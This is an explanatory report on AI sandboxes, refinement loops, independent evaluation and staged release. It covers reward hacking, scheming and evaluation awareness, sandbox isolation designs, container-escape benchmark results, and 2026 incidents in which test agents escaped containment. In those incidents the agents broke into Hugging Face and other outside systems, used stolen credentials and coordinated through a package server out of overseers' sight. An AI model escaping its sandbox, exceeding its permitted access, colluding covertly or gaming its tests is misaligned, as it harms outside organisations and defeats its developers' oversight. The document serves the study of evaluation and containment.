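# Sandboxes for refining AI models, with independent checks on what the models do

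## The idea and the assumptions behind it

In AI development, a sandbox is a monitored environment where a model can act while technical limits restrict its effects on the outside world. The term comes from computer security, where a sandbox limits what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may reach. AI developers want more than confinement, and *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as a controlled environment with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. Under this definition, a sealed computer that keeps no record of what ran on it is not a sandbox.

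A developer can use such an environment to improve a model as well as test it. The developer runs the model on tasks, scores what it did, changes it and runs it again, a cycle known as a refinement loop. People outside the company can then check the developer's claims about the model. Their work counts as external validation if their conclusions do not depend on the developer. The last step is staged deployment, in which the developer releases the model to increasingly large groups, or with increasingly wide permissions, and decides between stages whether to continue.

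### How developers make and change a model

A current language model is a neural network. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the predictions move closer to the text that actually follows. The resulting model can continue almost any document plausibly, but it is not yet very good at following instructions or finishing a job.

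Post-training supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on examples of the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually many times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The grader may be a test program, another model or a person. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The developer specifies what earns reward, but training reinforces any method that earns it, including methods nobody intended. This causes reward hacking, which OpenAI describes as exploiting shortcuts in a task or its scorer to get credit without showing the behaviour the test should measure.

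During training, the developer saves versions of the model, known as checkpoints, and can go back to them later. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes two ways a developer can respond to reward hacking. The developer can repair the faulty grader and restart from a checkpoint that predates the problem, or continue training with added data meant to overwrite the behaviour. Either can be reasonable, but the second option starts from a model that has already learned to exploit the grader, and someone who sees only the final version cannot easily tell which option the developer chose.

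### Why an agent needs somewhere to act

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. A reader can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent's conduct is harder to judge because each command depends on the output of the last one, and the damage it can do depends on which files, passwords and services it can access. Asking an agent whether it would delete someone else's files only tests what it writes about deletion. A tester has to fill the disk and let the agent work to learn what it does when a lack of space keeps it from finishing a task.

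The sandbox therefore has to resemble the real setting. Singapore's AI safety institute advises evaluators to reproduce the tools, guardrails, filters and stored memory that a system has in production, and considers this as important as the tests themselves. This advice conflicts with the sandbox's purpose of containing the model, because a working internet connection makes a test more realistic but also gives the model a way out.

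Each run produces a transcript, which is the full record of the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. When available, the chain of thought is also included. This is the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. A long run can produce more text than anyone wants to read, so developers rely on monitors. A monitor is a person, a rule or another model that checks the transcript and flags conduct for review.

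### A coding agent in five rounds

Suppose a developer has an agent that repairs software. Each task gives the agent a copy of a code repository with a known bug, a command line, a file editor and a local copy of the public library from which programmers download components. A grader runs the repository's tests and rewards the agent if they pass.

In round one the agent passes a good share of the tasks, but the transcripts show that in some runs it edited the failing test instead of fixing the bug. The developer locks the test files and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. In round two nobody finds an edited test, but the monitor flags runs in which the agent wrote code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The developer adds training examples of honest repairs and honest admissions of failure. In round three the agent finds a password in a configuration file and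 uses it to download a component without permission. The developer tightens the permissions and penalises the behaviour. The monitor flags a handful of runs in round four and none in round five.

The agent also passes a held-out test, whose contents and detailed results stay hidden from the people who train the model. The developer now plans to give the agent to its own engineers (internal deployment), then to a few customers, then to everyone.

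The clean fifth round has two possible explanations, and the score would be the same under either. The corrections may have removed the agent's tendency to take shortcuts, or five rounds of selection may have produced an agent whose shortcuts no longer resemble anything the monitor flags.

### Why testing only the finished model comes too late

The developer could skip outside scrutiny of the rounds and hand the finished agent to testers just before release. Until recently, outside evaluations often worked this way. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, compared the practice to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger falls on the buyer, but a powerful model can do harm before it is released. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it in-house,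 and an agent with goals its makers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training. METR still considered pre-release tests necessary, but it asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest.

By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

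Apollo Research also suggests testing models during training because scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, may be easier to detect then. It argues that a scheming model escapes detection in a final test only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint may show the tendency openly before further training hides it. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to spot during training, and notes that no scheming model has yet emerged in the wild. The case for testing earlier still seems good, partly because it delays the developer little. Outsiders can examine checkpoints while training continues, whereas testing the final version holds up the release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days for work that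 used to get weeks.

Much of the risk also lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives as examples whether a company's monitors cover every place the model runs and how the company responds to a warning. An outsider who receives only the round-five coding agent cannot learn either from it.

None of this makes any one moment the right time to test a model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when a released model gains new tools, and when outside developments change what users can get from it. OpenAI had been giving outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those groups generally could not see the training that happened between checkpoints.

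### Why the developer's own word was not enough

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications and information policy, judged that companies' assessments of their own models were unlikely to suffice, because a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. It took this view while accepting that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that testing under its own safety policy was insufficient, because such testing relied on the self-governance of single private companies.

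The problem can arise even when developers act in good faith. The coding agent's developer has a strong commercial reason to stop the agent from editing tests, because customers would notice. It has much less reason to look for a fault that leaves the product working well, and Apollo Research has the impression that the teams who would look for one are already rushed. Even if the developer searches thoroughly and finds nothing, it cannot prove this to others, because the proof is in training data and internal records that it will not publish. Some of that material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An outsider can address this by inspecting the material in confidence and publishing only the conclusion.

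But outside evaluators need to be free to publish unfavorable conclusions. Developers grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. One response is embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Anthropic and OpenAI started versions of this in autumn 2026, though researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI's access was far narrower than promised.

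### The argument and its six assumptions

The developer of the coding agent wants to show that the agent is fit to begin release and that people outside the company have good reason to agree. The argument for this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This safety case depends on six assumptions.

1. What the model does in the sandbox stays there. This property is containment. Without it every round of refinement is already a kind of release, and the versions that reach the outside world first are the ones nobody has corrected yet.

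2. Its conduct inside predicts its conduct outside. All evaluation depends on this, as *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out. It can fail because the sandbox lacks something that matters in real use, or through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition (right or wrong) that it is in a test. Five good rounds would then describe the agent's behaviour in the sandbox and nowhere else.

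3. The record shows what the model did, and someone can read it. The developer can correct only what it finds. If the agent acts through a channel that nobody logs, or if its written reasoning does not reflect what drives its actions, a round without flags is no evidence of good conduct.

4. Corrections remove the fault and not just its visible sign. Otherwise the loop trains the agent to get past the monitor, and the developer grows more confident while the fault stays where it was. OpenAI raised a version of this doubt about its own work in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025): training had cut covert behaviour, but the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded the result.

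5. Outsiders can check the first four without depending on the developer. If the developer chooses which transcripts they see, or can stop them publishing, they are passing on its word. The agent might be perfectly safe, but nobody outside would have good grounds for thinking so.

6. Widening exposure in steps catches what the sandbox misses while the harm is still reversible. No sandbox contains every situation that customers will create, so some faults will first appear in use. Small stages help only if someone notices the fault in time and can undo the damage. METR points to a limit here: a company can withdraw a model from the public, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as it keeps them.

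Singh and colleagues give a similar list of six filters that a sandbox result must pass before it supports a claim about deployment: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Containment corresponds to the first assumption above and observability to the third. The second can fail through poor fidelity, coverage or transfer. None of the filters corresponds to the fourth assumption, which matters here because the developer keeps changing the model in response to the results. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks developers to support four claims: that training did not reward subverting the developer, that strong tests find no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it in internal deployment, and that monitoring would detect subversive reasoning. These requirements are stricter but narrower. For example,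 a coding agent that cheats on its tests but does not try to subvert its developer could meet all four and still be unfit to sell.

Singh and colleagues cap confidence in a deployment claim at the strength of its weakest necessary piece of evidence, so strong support for five of the assumptions does not make up for weak support for the other one. Even that cap may be too generous, because all six must hold. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power). The real assumptions are not independent. A model that recognises tests undermines both the second and the fourth, so there are fewer separate things to go wrong, but each does more damage. The sixth assumption reduces the risk, because a careful release can catch some failures of the second, third and fourth.

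Staged release cannot make up for a failure of the first assumption, that the sandbox contains the model. Containment can fail completely in a single run during the first round, long before any release. The other assumptions can be partly true, and a developer can tolerate a monitor that misses a few runs or a sandbox that resembles the real world imperfectly.

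## What a sandbox is and how it isolates a model

Containment depends on what separates the model from everything else. Readers can't tell what that is from the word "sandbox" alone, because people use it for several kinds of test environment with quite different limits. Singh and colleagues distinguish these environments by what each one restricts and what conclusions its results can support.

| Environment | What it bounds | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
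|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks and a scoring method | How models compare on one narrow ability | Safety in use, or behaviour outside the task set |
| Simulator | A model of some part of the world | How a system responds to many repeatable, low-risk variations | That the real world would respond the same way |
| Cyber range | A closed network for practising attack and defence | How an attack unfolds and what defenders can observe | Physical safety or fitness for deployment |
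| Digital twin | A virtual copy of a real asset and the data links between them | How that asset behaves over its working life | Safe deployment (the links may also let attackers in) |
| Regulatory sandbox | A legal framework for limited, supervised trials | That a trial followed an approved process | That the technology works or is safe |
| AI sandbox | A whole experiment, with its technical, data and operational limits | What a system did under stated and recorded conditions | Anything outside those conditions |

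The categories overlap. The coding agent's repair tasks are a benchmark, and they become part of a sandbox when the developer runs them inside a monitored boundary, can stop a run and saves the records. The benchmark score is only the share of bugs the agent fixed, so it would be the same whether or not the agent used someone's password while fixing them.

### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues write a sandbox as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Their own example is a warehouse robot that handles a real load inside a guarded cell, but the parts fit the coding agent equally well:

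- U is the system under test: one checkpoint of the model, plus the instructions and software that turn it into an agent.
- E is the environment: the repository with its bug, the command line, the file editor and the local copy of the public library.
- B is the boundary: the walls, network rules and permissions between the run and the company's other systems.
- C is everything the experimenter can vary, such as the choice of bug, the free disk space, or whether a configuration file contains a password.
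- M is the monitoring: the log of commands and network requests, and the monitor that reads the transcript.
- I is the means of intervention: blocking a command, cutting a connection or ending the run.
- A is the bundle of artifacts that survives the run: the transcript, the exact checkpoint, the settings and the version of the grader.
- R is the residual risk that remains despite the controls, such as an undiscovered flaw in the boundary or a kind of repository that nobody tried.

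The definition distinguishes the sandbox from the record of what happens in it. The developer may have watched every command in round three, when the agent used a password it had found. But if nobody saved the permission settings from that round, an outsider cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule.

It also distinguishes claims about the sandbox from claims about deployment. A claim about the sandbox is that system U had some property P in the scenarios the developer ran, which are only part of C. For example, P might be that the agent edited no tests in round five. The deployment claim D, that the agent will not edit customers' tests either, needs further assumptions and evidence for each.

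### How weak evidence limits a claim

A reviewer can judge D by grading the evidence behind it. Singh and colleagues list fifteen dimensions of evidence, including observability, containment, reproducibility and transfer to real use. For a particular claim, they grade each dimension Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. A Strong grade for containment requires that someone has tested both the boundary and the means of intervention. A dimension with too little public evidence to grade counts as Absent.

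Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate claim D, and e(d) the grade of dimension d. The strongest grade the claim can have is then

L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D).

The case closest to the coding agent is an agent that scores well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test suites in which agents use self-hosted websites and simulated tools. With fixed task versions and complete records, observability and reproducibility can both be Strong. But if the developer claims that the agent can safely use real accounts, containment is Absent because the tests don't show that permission controls would contain it there. Support for the claim is therefore also Absent, and running ten times as many tasks would not change that. The developer can either test the permission controls or narrow the claim to completing tasks with the sandboxed tools.

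A sandbox can also include a guard, such as a control that blocks every write outside the repository, whatever the agent intends. The safety argument then rests mostly on the guard, so it needs separate evidence that the guard works, and the guard must not depend on anything the agent can tamper with.

The grades are only an ordering, so the rule gives no probability that a system is safe. Even strong grades throughout would not prove the claim, because weaknesses can interact. Choosing Rel(D) is the most contestable step, since a developer can improve its result by leaving out a dimension with a weak grade. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but only a reviewer who understands the system could catch it. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades in their own examples and ran no new experiments. The rule is mainly useful for deciding what to measure next.

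### Tools, host and network

Containment starts with where the model runs. In AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model stays outside the sandbox. Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, receives the model's requests and sends the commands that start all activity inside the sandbox. Because the model's weights are never in the sandbox, the agent can't copy them from there. AISI thinks evaluators may in future face agents that use the sandbox to attack Inspect's own code, and it is considering defences.

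The toolkit, which UK AISI released in August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network.

Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can call and whether it can run code. This works well for an agent that only needs to look things up. It is much less effective for the coding agent, because a command line gives access to nearly every program on the machine. Some developers try to forbid particular commands, but such lists can often be bypassed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports on a test of 1,709 of these lists from public code. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted commands fails more safely, because any command its author forgot stays blocked.

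Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach. Strength in one kind of isolation does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an agent in a secure virtual machine with an open internet connection can do harm online without escaping the virtual machine.

A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's code runs in Inspect's main process, and the sandbox runs only what the tool explicitly sends to it. A web search tool therefore still works when the sandbox has no network access.

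### Containers and virtual machines

How well a sandbox protects the host computer depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and the network, but they still use the host's kernel. Containers start quickly and use few computing resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among several virtual ones. An agent that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. gVisor, a third option, puts a substitute kernel between the programs and the host's kernel.

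AISI's toolkit uses Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes (which manages many containers at once) for more complex ones, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes a similar division for its own test platform. At the standard level, an agent usually runs in an ordinary container. At the strict level, it runs in gVisor or a small virtual machine, with most of its privileges removed, and the platform rejects any task that cannot run with every control in place. None of the hardened options can give the agent access to a graphics processor, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container if the operator allows it.

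The type of isolation does not by itself determine how secure a product is. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products with their default settings. During a light workload, the container product made 57 different kinds of request to the host's kernel, while the three products built on small virtual machines made 5, 13 and 22. The virtual machines did better on this measure, as expected. However, when the researchers counted how many of 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws were reachable from inside each product, one of the virtual machine products had the most, at 12, compared with 11 for the container product and 5 for gVisor. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and they declined to rank the products overall.

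They think the most important factor for an operator is how soon a product adopts security fixes. The delay ranged from zero to more than 471 days. AISI's documentation makes users responsible for keeping Docker secure. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but not whether the security updates are installed.

A sandbox also limits a run's processor time, memory, disk space and sometimes data traffic, so that a runaway agent cannot use up resources that other tests or the host need. A sandbox's limits can distort results. In some of METR's virtual machines, older 32-bit programs do not run and a browser's built-in sandbox fails, so the coding agent could fail a repair there for reasons unrelated to its skill. By default, Inspect keeps only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and gives no error when it discards the rest.

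### Permitted connections and credentials

Every permitted connection extends what the agent can reach, because the program at the other end has its own privileges. For example, the coding agent connects to a server that holds a local copy of the public library. If the server only hands out files it already has, the agent gains little. If it fetches missing files from the internet on request, a flaw in the server could give the agent internet access too. The isolation then depends on the server's security, even if the agent's own virtual machine has no flaws.

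AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* shows how much an agent can learn from a few connections. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, into a sandbox and blocked all outside access except internal relays to the language models that powered the agent. AISI then asked the agent to find out where it was and why. OpenClaw identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. One request to a relay returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

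Because the institute had asked OpenClaw to investigate, the experiment shows what an agent could find when it looked, but not how often agents would look unprompted. It also shows a drawback of running the agent's own software inside the sandbox, since the sandbox then needs a connection out to a model. In Inspect's usual arrangement, that connection stays outside the sandbox.

METR's platform starts every sandbox without internet access. At the strict level, the people running the evaluation name the exact hosts an agent may reach, and a task's settings cannot add others. METR also advises treating any tool that runs on a model provider's servers as network access, because the sandbox's rules do not apply there. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration has no network, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, and Docker's default allows outbound internet access. Someone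 who writes a custom file just to set a memory limit can therefore give the agent internet access by accident.

Credentials extend an agent's reach in the same way, since an agent with a password can do whatever the password's owner is allowed to do. The password in round three of the coding agent's refinement was dangerous only if it worked on a system that mattered. A developer can stock the sandbox with credentials made for the test, which have narrow permissions and expire quickly. AISI gave OpenClaw only dummy keys, and one system in Rashidi's survey withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends.

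Developers could not test much of what they want to in a sandbox with no outside connections, though it would be simpler. Many of AISI's evaluations need outside services, for example to see how an agent handles malicious web pages or third-party tools. An agent can also infer from an empty environment that it is being tested. In security work, the software in a sealed sandbox gradually becomes outdated and stops resembling what is in use. Testing against live systems avoids this, but Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that it risks real damage and makes results hard to compare. They suggest using a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and a second set that evaluators keep updating.

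### How well containers hold: SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of containers. To make this safe, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues ran the container inside a virtual machine that had no known vulnerabilities (*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). The virtual machine held a file with a secret string that a model could not reach from inside the container. A model that submitted the string had escaped the container but was still inside the virtual machine.

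The designers built a known weakness into each of the 18 scenarios. Four scenarios involve orchestration (the software that manages groups of containers), eight involve the software that runs a container, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated the scenarios' difficulty from 1 to 5. The models had a command line and were told to escape, but not which weakness was present. Nobody monitored them or tried to stop them.

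In the original results, each model had five attempts per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The strongest models reliably exploited common configuration mistakes, such as excessive privileges, which would take a security professional less than half an hour to exploit. On the middle level, which mostly involved known software flaws, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. No model succeeded on either of the two hardest levels. Every successful breakout used a vulnerability that was already public, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

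Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost around a dollar. An agent's failure to escape a container on a small budget is therefore poor evidence that the container would hold an agent with a larger one.

The reassuring part of these results was out of date in less than two months, when Marchand and colleagues updated the paper with tests of newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. They compared this with a figure of 56 percent for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates how much of the gain came from the model, because the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Even so, a container with one of these weaknesses should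 no longer count as a barrier to the best models.

In the longer runs, models also sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it, typically early in the attempt, and could then do nothing more. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts involved a crash. Success on the harder scenarios levelled off as budgets grew, but crashes account for much of that, so the levelling off is weak evidence of a limit on the models' ability. Marchand and colleagues reasonably counted crashes as failures, because a crash in real use would end the agent's run and attract attention.

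These results don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained sandbox, because every scenario contained a planted weakness and breaking out of the virtual machine was outside the test's scope. They also don't show how often models try to escape without being asked. The real containment failures of 2026 are more direct evidence on that question. The results do make it fairly clear that a container alone is not enough, which agrees with older advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum and recommends adding a container inside the virtual machine.

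### Why the test environment must be more secure than its target

During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unintended routes to the secret string, two of them through default login details in the virtual machine. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that evaluators should expect this. If a test asks an agent to find a flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library that runs on an average Linux system, breaking the system and reading the answer may be easier than finding the flaw. An agent that does this breaks containment and gets full marks without showing the ability under test. To avoid this, the environment must be harder to break than the target.

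The argument is about security tests, but it also applies to the coding agent, because reward hacking becomes likely when tampering with the grader takes less effort than fixing a difficult bug. The grader and the correct answers should therefore be kept where the agent can't access them. The logs should be kept there too, because an agent that can alter its own record can make evidence look stronger than it is.

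Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish outer protections built into the environment, such as separate machines and network rules, from inner protections that come from the model's training, such as a tendency to refuse to attempt an escape. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and that this is a mistake when the test rewards thinking like an attacker.

The escape results show how easily a model's unwillingness to escape can be mistaken for effective containment. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for the older GPT-5. But in 92.3 percent of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out, and refusals were common in its transcripts. Marchand and colleagues suspect that changes in training reduced its skill as an agent, but they cannot confirm the cause. If unwillingness explains part of the drop, the container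 was no stronger against GPT-5.2 than GPT-5's score suggests, and a version of GPT-5.2 that refused less might escape more often.

No outer protection is perfect, so evaluators need a way to decide when one is good enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose instructing an agent to cheat and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent has not succeeded after spending, say, $10,000. They also recommend canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it should not have, and its score is void. The spending test is cheap and concrete, but its result goes out of date quickly. A sandbox that passed with Opus 4.5 as the attacker would need a new test for Mythos Preview, and a developer whose model improves every round would have to keep repeating the test.

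Outer protections also don't prevent misconduct within the permitted area. As METR writes, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." The coding agent can write deceptive code in its own repository without crossing the boundary. For high-risk runs, METR recommends having a person review tool calls as they happen, with the power to end the run.

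## Containment failures in 2026

The first of the six assumptions, that what a model does in the sandbox stays there, failed repeatedly in 2026. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI disclosed that agents being tested had acted against real people or organisations outside the sandbox.

Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which the tester asks an agent to break into a computer system built for the test. Developers usually switch off a model's safeguards for such tests, including the filters that block hacking requests, to measure the most the model could do for an attacker. The sandbox is then the main protection for people outside the test.

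The failures were of four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Case | What the testers relied on | What was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary defeated | OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, July | Containers without direct internet access, and a package server inside the company | A package server with unknown flaws that could fetch from the internet |
| A monitored channel that leaked | OpenAI's web cache, May | A service that fetched web content under central controls | A service that also let agents write to outside sites |
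| A boundary never there | Tests in Irregular's environments for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | A sealed simulation | An open internet connection |
| Access given on purpose | AISI's cyber tests, July | Virtual machines around AISI's own systems, and the models' training | The virtual machines held, but the training did not stop two of the models |

A defeated boundary is a harder problem than a missing one. A missing boundary can be fixed with a check that somebody should have made anyway, but a model can defeat a boundary even after the tester has fixed every flaw it knew about.

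### OpenAI's agents and the package server

OpenAI lost containment through a package server much like the one in the coding agent's sandbox.

OpenAI's technical report describes a routine test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards in place, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each run had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. Agents that needed software got it from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran inside its research network.

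This arrangement was supposed to let agents install software without contacting the outside world. But the server could fetch material from outside, it had unknown flaws, and many separate runs shared one credential for it. It therefore gave agents a possible route to the internet and a way to reach one another.

The failures began months earlier, during ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents it could not open. It attacked the package server to get internet access, but failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from these messages.

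Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it with fixes, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

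The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents had used it to reach the internet again.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to their test found exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used these credentials, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and to download four private code repositories. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the record with METR (2026) and counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated.

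Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company could not tell who was behind it. When it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company finished the analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

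OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its research systems, and on 20 July it approached Hugging Face about credentials it had found there. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. This was 12 days after agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and 55 days after they first did so through the old one.

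The damage was small compared with the access. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with security tests and their solutions, according to later Hugging Face findings quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents also used an account at another company to store material, and took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, but the agents gained administrator control over parts of its research infrastructure. On 19 July a different unreleased model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left on the package server, so ending the original runs would not have undone everything those agents had made possible.

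Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why OpenAI did not face charges under the main US computer crime law, and compared the incident with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab.

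OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment, moved all the affected workloads into small virtual machines and at first blocked all their outbound connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its new design puts high-risk runs behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough for agents to escape. It also plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, which is sensible given how quickly agents found a way through the rebuilt server in July.

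### The web cache

Some of OpenAI's research runs had a second route to the web. Certain tasks needed a browser, so an internal service called WebCache fetched internet content for agents under central controls. These controls were meant to keep agents from reaching forbidden destinations and to make their network activity visible.

On 26 May, in a research run unrelated to the July tests, agents used WebCache for more than reading. They found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to create a repository. They also set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform that fetched pages from elsewhere for them. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity contributed to the July intrusion, and it reports no damage beyond the use of other people's credentials and accounts.

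OpenAI can now date these events to the minute, so the channel's records were good, but they did not stop the events because nobody acted on them in time. A web request also sends information out, so a service meant only for reading can let an agent write unless its controls check what the agent sends.

In July OpenAI sharply reduced the connections to WebCache. Under the new rules, high-risk runs may use only a cached service for specific work, and other runs may fetch live pages only case by case. These rules reduce the risk, but they depend on the same kind of control that leaked in May.

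### Tests with an unnoticed connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a secret on another machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the secret. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a working internet connection, so Claude could get online without defeating any barrier.

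Nobody noticed the six runs when they happened, the earliest in April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and found all six the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions either.

That review missed an incident in January when, according to SecurityWeek, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into an outside system during one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic found the incident only in August, when it came across an overlooked batch of transcripts while gathering material for METR's investigation. Anthropic might not have found it without having to prepare records for an outsider.

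Anthropic then searched far more widely, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, though it depends partly on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.

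Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. It has promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to apply stricter checks to the companies that supply its test environments. It also thinks part of the fix may be simple, because Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope.

### How three models reacted to real targets

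Each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved a different model, and in each there were signs that the target was real.

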